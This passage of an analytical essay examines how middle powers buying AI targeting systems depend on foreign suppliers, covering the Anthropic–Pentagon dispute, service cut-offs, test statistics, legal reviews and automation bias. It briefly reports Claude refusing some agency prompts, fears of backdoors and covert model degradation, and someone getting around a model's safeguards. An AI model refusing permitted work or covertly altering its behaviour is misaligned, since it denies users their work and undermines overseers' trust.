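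The buyer may know the base model's name and version and can see how it responds. The developer usually withholds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the details of the training method, so the buyer can't tell in advance what the model will refuse to do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when it used the commercial version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Claude refused some of its prompts. The government version would have suited the agency better. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A foreign force with the wrong version could see the model refuse its prompts while it is planning a strike.

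Suppliers tend to describe training data only in general terms. They withhold the images because they are valuable, because someone else owns them or because an army has classified them. The buyer then can't find out whether the training images include trucks like the ones in its own region. It also can't find out whether they include its test images, which would make the model look better in the test than it is. The buyer should therefore test with footage that it collected itself and never shared.

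Staff can see more of the application than of any other layer, including the map, the target list and some settings. But vendors often treat the ranking formula as a trade secret. An officer can see that the truck ranks fourth, but not whether it would have ranked much lower without the residents' posts. A vendor could let the buyer check this without revealing the formula, by allowing the buyer to remove one input and run the ranking again.

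Updates usually come with notes on new features and fixes. Unless the notes give error rates for each version, the buyer doesn't know whether the new model is better or worse at finding launchers. The logs record who approved a target, but the model's score and the candidates it discarded may stay in the vendor's format or not be saved at all.

Military secrecy also limits what the supplier can see. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Pentagon enters into Claude, and the safety monitor in the government version records risk scores that the company can't read. After a mistaken strike, the force would have the inputs and the developer would know how it had trained the model, so investigators would need help from both.

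### Rafale and the limits of source code

Buyers of military technology had this problem before AI. When India bought the Rafale fighter, France withheld the source code for its radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, according to Gupta. Indian analysts have called this buying a jet "without its brain". Because India lacks the code, it needs French authorisation for any substantial modification, including integrating its own weapons.

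The dispute over the Rafale is mostly about whether India can modify the aircraft. India can already fly it and measure the radar's range. With the source code, its engineers could also trace much of the aircraft's behaviour to rules that French programmers wrote, and then change those rules.

A detection model recognises a rocket launcher by combining the pixels of an image with the model's weights, which may number in the millions or billions. The code describes how to combine them, but nobody wrote the rule for recognising a launcher. A buyer could therefore own all the code and weights and still be unable to explain why a truck scored 0.81 and not 0.4. Gupta argues that AI targeting systems repeat the Rafale dependency at every layer. Gupta seems right about the need for permission, but the remedy is different, because an auditor with a working copy of the model and good test images can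 learn more than one who has only the source code.

An update can also replace all the weights at once. In the hypothetical region with 10,000 trucks, of which 100 carry launchers, a new version might still find 90 launchers but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the other trucks instead of 1 per cent. It would still sort almost 98 per cent of all trucks correctly, but it would flag 288 trucks instead of 189. Fewer than a third of those 288 would carry launchers, and a full review would take 48 hours instead of 31.5. Analysts who had been keeping up would fall behind, and they could not find the reason on their screens.

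A vendor can update the model overnight if it hosts the system. A buyer that hosts its own copy can test the new version before installing it, and may also have to repeat its legal review.

### The Anthropic dispute

Lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) have produced unusually detailed public evidence of what a powerful buyer can inspect. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. The Department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

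In this dispute the customer expelled the supplier, though commentators often cite the case as a warning about suppliers. Anthropic didn't withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another one.

Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box with possible backdoors. A foreign buyer could have the same fears about any American model.

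The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found almost no basis for these concerns. Once Claude is running on the Department's systems, it is static, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. A new version is a separately trained model that replaces the old one. Before operational use, the Department and outside cloud providers test it without Anthropic's supervision, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, but the government had strong reason to contradict it and didn't. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

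On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and held that the person needs no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national-security work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority accepted that such a risk could exist even if Anthropic can't access a deployed model. The company shapes each new version through training, and the Department can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude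 Supply Label* (2026) quotes from the opinion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, and that a contractor that openly enforces its own terms commits neither. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, a supplier might also count as a risk if it can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Most software companies can do at least one of these.

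The two rulings agree more than their outcomes suggest. A force with its own copy of a model can keep the maker from interfering with that copy. But to get a better model, the force has to accept what the maker has trained into the next one or find another maker.

The California court set aside the designation under the narrower law on 27 August, and its injunction against that designation stands. The other designation, which the appeals court upheld, remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's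 Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Most middle powers would have a weaker position than the Pentagon, which had its own copy of the model, its own evaluators and a choice of American vendors. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. An importing state might negotiate for a local copy and the right to test it, but it can't compel an American company to comply. In the United Kingdom, evaluators' access to the leading American models depends on trust and goodwill, according to War on the Rocks. This comparison partly supports the claim that importing a system widens the audit gap. The court records establish that the Pentagon could test Claude, a language model, but contain little about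 how well it did so or about the accuracy of targeting.

### Services that suppliers have cut off

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in public at the White House. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause on 5 March, and the United States lifted it on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. The American government also suspended Ukrainian accounts on an imagery service run by the satellite company Maxar. Ukraine kept its weapons and its own software but had less information to use with them.

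That September, Microsoft decided on its own to disable some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company's review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Other services to Israel continued. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the archive before the shut-off, so the withdrawal may have disrupted its work fairly little. A smaller force with nowhere to move its data would have had a harder time.

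Planet Labs had already delayed its images of the Middle East when, at the request of the White House, it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. Bloomberg, which Gupta quotes, reported that the company would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. A force might have used these images to find targets or to check another system's recommendations. If it used them for checking, it would lose the independent information that an override requires.

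The fastest withdrawal was the shut-off of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026). Its older models stayed online (NewsGhana, *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*).

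Anthropic believed the government acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a weakness the company called narrow. The government later lifted the order. There is no public evidence that the shut-off affected a targeting system, but a force that relied on either model would have had no time to prepare. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

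Gupta adds a case from 2022, when Elon Musk decided not to activate the Starlink satellite service for Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships off Crimea. A contract for existing coverage would not have prevented this, because Musk was refusing to extend the service.

### Remote disabling and silent degradation

In each of these cases, a government or company stopped something that ran through the supplier's own systems, such as a data feed or a hosted model. None involved a supplier remotely disabling a program installed on a customer's servers. British policymakers worry about such a "kill switch", while Palantir says NATO's version of Maven has none. Outsiders can't check this, but it is at least plausible for software that runs on NATO's own servers, with NATO controlling the updates.

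Gupta considers a "soft kill switch" more insidious. A supplier could slow the model's responses, quietly make it less accurate or replace the best version with an older one, and the supplier's government could deny everything. There is no documented military case, but that is weak reassurance because the supplier would hide the change and a buyer without its own tests might never notice.

The harm would depend on the task. Gupta warns that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike, which might be true for an air defence gun tracking a missile. The same delay would make no difference to staff who spend ten minutes on each truck, but a drop in accuracy would harm their work.

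A buyer can detect such a drop if it has enough labelled images. Suppose the supplier secretly raises the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent. In a test on 100 pictures of ordinary trucks, the expected number of false alarms rises from one to two, a difference that could easily be chance. On 5,000 pictures it rises from 50 to 100, and chance would almost never produce a jump that large. The buyer would need to repeat the test regularly without the supplier recognising it, which is difficult with a hosted model because the test images pass through the supplier's servers.

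### Contract terms and local copies

Audit rights would let a buyer run its own tests, read the logs and see the supplier's error rates. They are most valuable before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. But a right to test is of little use to a force that lacks test images or people who can interpret the results. The published accounts of NATO's and Poland's purchases don't show whether either contract includes a right to test.

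Suppliers can easily notify buyers when a model changes. Gupta proposes that contracts require companies to disclose material changes in a model's capability or accuracy, along with its architecture and the origin of its training data. The buyer should also have the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, because notice alone would warn it of possible problems without letting it refuse the change.

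Gupta would also prohibit suppliers from withdrawing services unilaterally during a conflict. Such a clause might have restrained Microsoft, which acted under its own policy. It wouldn't have helped in June 2026, because a contract would not have allowed Anthropic to ignore a government order. The customer might win compensation later, but it would still lose access to the model that evening.

In escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Business customers have long used escrow for source code. A deposit for an AI system would also need the weights and the software that runs them, and preferably the data and instructions for retraining. If the third party is American, the US government can order it not to release the copy. The deposit would be safer in the buyer's own country, where the force could also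 practise restoring the system from it.

Locally hosted weights offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off. The supplier can't reach them if the buyer allows no remote connection, and an audit stays valid as long as the version stays the same. But the force needs its own processors and engineers, and the model will become outdated without new data. Testing may also miss a backdoor that is triggered only by one rare condition. Some developers may refuse to give their best weights to a foreign government.

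Using several suppliers reduces dependence on any one company. By 2 May 2026, for example, the Pentagon had finalised agreements with seven American companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to Gupta. A second model can also give an analyst another assessment of the truck, if its developer trained it on different data. But it adds another system to test, and a middle power that buys from two American companies still depends on one government. In June 2026 Washington also pressed OpenAI to limit access to its newest model, according to Winter-Levy, so a customer of both companies could have lost access to the best models from both. Adding a Chinese supplier would spread that risk, though China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with the state's security services.

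Replacing a supplier was slow even for the Pentagon, which allowed 180 days to remove Claude despite calling the need to exclude it urgent. A force that expects to change models during a war should install and test the replacement beforehand.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments want to go further and develop AI that they control. The Chatham House research paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereign AI as strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in its own interests. It recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and combining AI from several of them. The paper accepts that some dependence on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable and argues for more control over how a country uses AI, a much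 more modest aim than independence. Brookings likewise holds that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice.

Gupta objects that national models still run on foreign hardware, as South Korea's does even though the country has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI. Gupta says 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. A state may know exactly what its model produces but have no control over the next shipment of chips.

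The objection is strong against any claim of full independence, but a country would feel the loss of chip supplies more slowly than the loss of a hosted service. If Washington blocked chip exports to South Korea, the processors already in Korean data centres would keep working. The country would struggle to expand or replace them, and the damage would grow over months or years. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. If Gupta's figure for India is right, much of that country's computing is similarly exposed, because an American company that rents out the servers running a national model can cut off access just as quickly.

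A detector for drone video needs far less computing power than a leading language model, so a force can store enough hardware to keep it running. A force that trained the detector itself also knows what the training data contained, which may matter more for auditing a narrow targeting tool than owning the chip factory. Gupta concedes that national programmes are right to try to reduce opacity.

A national model has to be good enough, however, or commanders will want the foreign one back. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a state loses little by using a model it can inspect. If it is large and progress is fast, the United States will have more reason to restrict its best models, and the article recommends that middle powers seek leverage by controlling something the AI industry needs. The Netherlands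 has ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. This leverage might secure Dutch access to an American model, but Dutch officers would still need a copy they could test.

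## Why test results do not travel with the system

A force that negotiates the right to test its own copy still has to run the tests, because the supplier's results describe how the model performed on the supplier's data. Gunners have tables that correct for the effects of temperature and wind on a shell's flight, but no table converts a detection rate measured in Arizona into one for Bengal.

A model's error rate can double, even if its code, weights and chips stay the same, when the data it processes in use differs from the data developers used to train or test it. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

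### What changes from one war to the next

Terrain is the most obvious way that conditions in use can differ from those in training or testing. A model trained mostly on images of launchers on sand may have learned to rely partly on the sand. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls this brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes because of variations that a person would consider irrelevant. It gives the example of a system trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. The system may do badly in tropical or East Asian settings, even though its training data included them, because developers repeatedly tuned it to perform well in Europe. A buyer in Southeast Asia would therefore learn little from a successful trial in Poland.

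A change of sensor can reduce a targeting system's accuracy as much as a change of country. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental American program whose real success rate was closer to 25 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson explained that it had been trained on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then had to find several missiles from almost overhead. Its confidence scores stayed high when it was wrong, so an analyst who relied on them would have had no warning.

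Speech and text vary too. Software that sorts intercepted calls may have learned the Arabic of news broadcasts but not a rural dialect on a bad radio link, and the word for melons can mean grenades in one valley and fruit in the next. An image model trained mostly on fighters in uniform may overlook fighters in robes and flag a farmer in a surplus army jacket. Where herders carry rifles, even a correctly detected rifle is much weaker evidence that someone is a fighter than it was in the test.

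An enemy also looks for a model's weaknesses and deliberately changes the data to exploit them. If one pattern of netting fools the software, every launcher may soon have it, and a failure that affected 2 per cent of the test images then affects most of the real targets. Wooden dummies cause the opposite error, and the attacker can waste a missile on each one. Ordinary battle damage can also cause errors unintentionally. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, mentions that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

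### Maven's accuracy

The best-known measurements of this problem come from Maven, and they are old. According to Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Neither account gives the rate of false alarms. They also omit the soldiers' score in snow, so some of Maven's drop may reflect poor images more than a poor model.

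Two accuracy figures from Maven's first months seem to conflict but could both be right. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm, which the team sent to the Middle East in December 2017, was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. A program may correctly identify four out of five objects when objects are present and still raise mostly false alarms over miles of empty scrub.

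No public accuracy figure appears to have replaced the one from 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but its measure from those exercises was how few people a targeting cell needed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven has also moved from deserts to the South China Sea, as Manson discussed with The Wire China. Today's models are probably much better than those of 2024. The old figures are evidence that a leading military's system could lose half its accuracy when the weather changed, but they don't measure how well the system Poland has bought performs.

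A detector that finds only 60 per cent of tanks can still be useful for searching images, provided a person checks each find. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. If software finds six out of ten tanks in images that nobody would have opened, the force has six more tanks to check. But the force cannot conclude that an area is empty when the software finds nothing there, because the software misses four tanks in ten.

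### Illustration: how often a flag is right

Suppose software screens 100,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are true targets. It flags 90 per cent of the true targets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). The force then takes the same software to a region where 10 per cent of people are true targets, and both rates stay the same.

| | 1 per cent are targets | 10 per cent are targets |
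|---|---|---|
| True targets | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 9,000 |
| Missed targets | 100 | 1,000 |
| False flags | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 15% | about 67% |

In symbols, if p is the proportion of true targets, the share of flags that are right is:

(sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A supplier could truthfully advertise that two flags in three are right, while a buyer with fewer enemies among its population could find that only one in six is. Overall accuracy hides this difference, as it did with the trucks, because it is 94.95 per cent in the first region and 94.5 per cent in the second.

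The proportion of targets in the population can also change during a campaign. If nine in ten of the targets leave the second region, 1,000 remain among 91,000 people. The software now produces 900 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 67 to about 17 per cent. The software has not changed, but staff who learned to trust its list in the first week would be wrong to trust it in the tenth.

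### Illustration: how many trials are enough

Some errors should almost never happen, such as marking an ambulance as a rocket launcher. Suppose a force tests a model on 300 ambulances and the model never makes that mistake. Its true error rate could still be one in 200, because a model with that rate has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without an error.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3 ÷ n. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. After 300 trials without an error, the bound is about 1 per cent. To show a rate below one in a thousand, the force needs about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error raises the number of trials needed for the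 1 per cent bound from 300 to about 475.

The trials have to be independent, and 300 frames from one flight over one ambulance are closer to one trial than to 300. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. A force that wants the same assurance in desert, forest, town and snow, using drone video, satellite photographs and radar, needs 300 trials for each of the twelve combinations, or 3,600 in total.

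Large failures take much less testing to find. If a model recognises 60 per cent of tanks in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, 50 pictures of tanks in each condition would usually be enough to show the difference. A small air force could run that test in a few weeks of winter flying, even if the supplier withholds the code and the weights. It could then learn when to leave the software switched off, though it couldn't prove that the software is safe.

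### What a test programme needs

The most expensive requirement is labelled data that resembles the expected war. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that training one algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. If each of those needed its own images, training them all would take 240,000, not counting the images needed for testing.

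Pictures of enemy equipment are scarce because few people can film a Russian or Chinese air defence missile from every angle, as a car maker can with pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly generate synthetic images from real ones, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Synthetic images can fill gaps in training, but they make a poor final test because they contain only the variations their makers thought of. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that it's almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations can't fully replicate one.

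A force therefore also needs ranges, where it can hide real vehicles under real trees in bad weather. Exercises can partly serve this purpose. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop Maven with technology companies. The soldiers who would use the software could complain directly to the engineers who wrote it. But an exercise meant to improve a product doesn't automatically produce an independent measure of the product's errors.

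In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to fool the model with netting, decoys, paint or false radio traffic. The results can't be averaged with those of other tests, because the enemy will repeat whatever works. The evaluators should have no stake in the sale or the programme's schedule. After every update, they need to repeat the tests on images the developer has never seen.

The test report should state the test conditions as well as the score. Blanchard and Bruun list the conditions that affect both the system's performance and the user's ability to foresee risk: how much the force knows about the environment in advance, how well the force can observe it, and how cluttered and changeable the environment is. A buyer could compare the reported conditions with those on its own border before deciding which results to believe.

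### Who can run such tests

The United States has the most visible testing system. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot to accredit AI models that analyse satellite and aerial images, and it has ensured that its own models can run on other machine learning platforms. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that accreditation would improve trust, speed up adoption and identify weaknesses (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to MeriTalk, NGA then created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which summarises a model's purpose and performance. It had accredited two models by 2025, including one from its own Maven programme. In May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

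This testing system has weaknesses. NGA had accredited only two models, compared with the two dozen algorithms that went to Ukraine, though it may have accredited more since. NGA also produced Maven's computer vision models, so in that case it accredited its own work. The Pentagon's more independent test office lost about half its staff in a reorganisation that Hegseth ordered in May 2025.

Australia's rules are unusually detailed. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), published in March, covers AI from research to decommissioning. It requires that uses be lawful, follow a set of principles and have controls proportionate to their risk, including "robust Test and Evaluation" and reviews after incidents. A system must perform reliably in well-defined uses. Staff must also be able to trace how its inputs relate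 to its outputs, which may be difficult with an imported model.

Under the policy, a named official, the Accountable Officer, answers for the system at every stage. The most practical rule is that this officer must document the system's risks and limitations and communicate them before handing responsibility to someone else. If engineers tested a detector only in dry regions, the officer who takes it to the tropics should be told.

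But the policy sets no accuracy threshold and doesn't specify a test range or how many evaluators Australia has. It leaves the new Defence AI Centre to develop ways of monitoring compliance. It also excludes the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts communications and follows its own AI framework, so different rules may apply to two sources of evidence about the same target.

JSP 936, Britain's November 2024 directive on dependable military AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The Ministry of Defence has also appointed officers responsible for AI in its component organisations.

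India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 that sort AI-equipped weapons projects by risk and send the riskier ones to legal and technical review. South Korea opened a defence AI centre within its Agency for Defense Development in 2024. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing network that would use centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator.

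These frameworks are evidence of intent but not of capacity, which depends on evaluators, ranges and labelled images. Governments rarely disclose these, so any ranking of these countries would be guesswork. The American advantage over an importer is easier to infer. The Maven team chose two dozen algorithms from 1,500, so it needed some way to find out which ones failed. A buyer gets a model that others chose for their own war, and there is no public evidence that NATO or Poland receives the test results behind that choice. Importing a system therefore probably widens the gap in testing, although the evidence is indirect.

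### How the American buying rules treat human oversight

American testing may be the best available, but the rules meant to require it are patchy. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* used policy scenario analysis to compare its imagined targeting programme with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. It took both through the same rules to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the acquisition pathway.

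For each programme, the study examined five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. It rated the guidance on each as explicit, partial or absent. "Explicit" meant that a rule gave a direct instruction, assigned a role or set a condition for a decision. "Partial" meant that the guidance was relevant but not sufficient for different offices to apply it in the same way.

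For the targeting system, only testing was rated "explicit", and the other four concerns were rated "partial". No required planning document covers human oversight, so a programme office could buy a targeting system without writing down how an operator would override it. The ordinary rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, whose calculations an operator can check against known inputs.

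Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The core instructions say little about performance that varies with conditions, so an office that overlooks the supplement may test a detector the same way it would test a flight planner. The rules also set no threshold for how much performance may decline before someone must retrain the model. An office may also treat a new model as a routine software update.

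A single analyst with experience of defence acquisition assigned all the ratings, so there was no second set to compare them with. The study supports the rival claim to the extent that the weakness exists in the country that developed Maven. According to the study, allies have modelled their own reforms on American acquisition practice, which is one way the weakness could spread.

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, recommends that agencies control their own test data, make sure the data reflect the conditions of use, and set standards that a new version must meet before deployment. It also supports independent evaluation and the ability to return to an earlier version. A middle power could copy these terms into its own contracts if it had the images and staff to use them.

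### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to buyers as well as developers, and an American review can't fulfil it for a buyer, because the buyer may have different treaty obligations and different plans for the system. The lawyers doing the review also need test results, because they can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians if nobody has measured how often it confuses them.

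More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but researchers usually put the number known to have a regular review procedure at about twenty or fewer. There is no official count, and states don't have to publish their reviews, so others may conduct them quietly. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons under its own policy. India, Turkey and Israel haven't joined either. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty to review is arguably customary law that binds these states anyway, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree.

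It's also unclear whether the duty of legal review covers decision support. A ranked list of targets is not plainly a weapon. Binoculars also help soldiers choose targets, and nobody expects a legal review of them. But a force that lets software decide which of sixty trucks its staff will look at has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. This second argument seems stronger when the list largely determines what the force attacks than when the tool only tidies up a map. Under Australia's policy, staff are to seek legal advice as early as possible about "AI in a weapon system", but the policy leaves unclear whether that includes a target list.

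A review at the time of purchase can become outdated if the model changes or the force starts using it for something else. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change should lead to a new review. They also think that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could, in principle, have satisfied the formal criteria of a review, since much of the danger comes from the speed and scale of their use. A review of the software alone would miss that danger.

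The Cove proposes that Australia publish a rule for repeating the review when a decision support model is "updated, retrained, or replaced". It describes Australian policy as committing to a review at acquisition, but the policy's looser wording provides for reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle". A published rule would stop a busy programme office from deciding that no review was required.

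If every update needed a legal review, a force with two dozen detection models and quarterly updates would need 96 reviews a year, and lawyers under that pressure would probably start approving them in batches. A graduated rule would be easier to follow. Engineers would test every new version on the same protected set of images, and the lawyers would repeat their review only if the error rates passed an agreed limit, the supplier replaced the model, or the force gave it a new task.

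Australian forces may also receive recommendations from an ally's model that Australia has never reviewed. The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to act on one. It suggests that units flag any recommendation that comes from a partner's model or a recently updated one. The flag would require fuller records and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. This would help investigators more than the commander, who would still have to decide before anyone could test the model.

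### Pooled test centres and shared results

Few middle powers can afford all this alone, so sharing the work is an obvious remedy. If six states divided the 3,600 trials in the earlier illustration, each would run 600. They could also share a range, a team of specialists in deception and a collection of enemy equipment. Common methods would make their results comparable, and the states could start from a model practice for testing military AI that Blanchard and Bruun cite, which appeared in December 2024.

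Distribution shift limits how much countries can gain by pooling test data. A Russian launcher looks much the same in Finland as in Romania, so pictures of launchers are worth sharing. But the software mistakes farm trucks, road traffic and clothing for targets, and these differ from one country to the next. A shared centre could therefore give its members a fair estimate of how many launchers a model misses, but each member would have to collect images of its own ordinary scenes to measure false alarms. Results also vary with the season, so Finland's tests in snow might be useful to Poland in January but misleading in July.

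Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because a table of the conditions in which a detector fails also shows an enemy how to hide from it, and every additional member makes a leak more likely. Members could share the full results with a few cleared evaluators and give everyone else only the list of conditions in which the detector passed. The centre would also have to keep its test images from suppliers, and it shouldn't depend on their fees.

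NATO has the best chance of pooling test results, because its members already share classified networks, a version of Maven and a probable enemy. States outside such an alliance share less. Those that bought the same Turkish drone could in theory form a user group, as owners of the same fighter aircraft do for maintenance. But some of them may be rivals, and a force that expects to fight its neighbour won't want to tell a shared centre when its software fails to detect targets.

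## Why operators accept or reject a recommendation

A force that tests its software learns how often the software is wrong, but its operators still have to judge whether each alert is correct, usually with less time and less evidence than the testers had.

Operators with automation bias accept bad recommendations. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. An operator who strikes a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission, while one who sends a convoy past a real launcher because the map showed nothing there makes an error of omission.

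Operators with algorithm aversion reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. If an analyst removes a correctly identified launcher from the target list because he distrusts computers, the enemy may still fire it.

Being able to reject recommendations only helps if operators reject the wrong ones and accept the right ones. A force can't tell whether they are doing so unless it knows how accurate its system is. Special operators in Somalia who disconnected an early version of Maven were probably right to, because its detections there were reportedly wrong more than half the time. Without that figure, their decision could look like undue distrust. A buyer with no test results of its own doesn't know whether to train its operators to be more sceptical or less.

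The design of the job matters as well as the person doing it. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that giving people nothing to do except approve is a design failure, because their attention drifts and their skills decay until they can no longer supervise the system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* adds that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

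### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches in total, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

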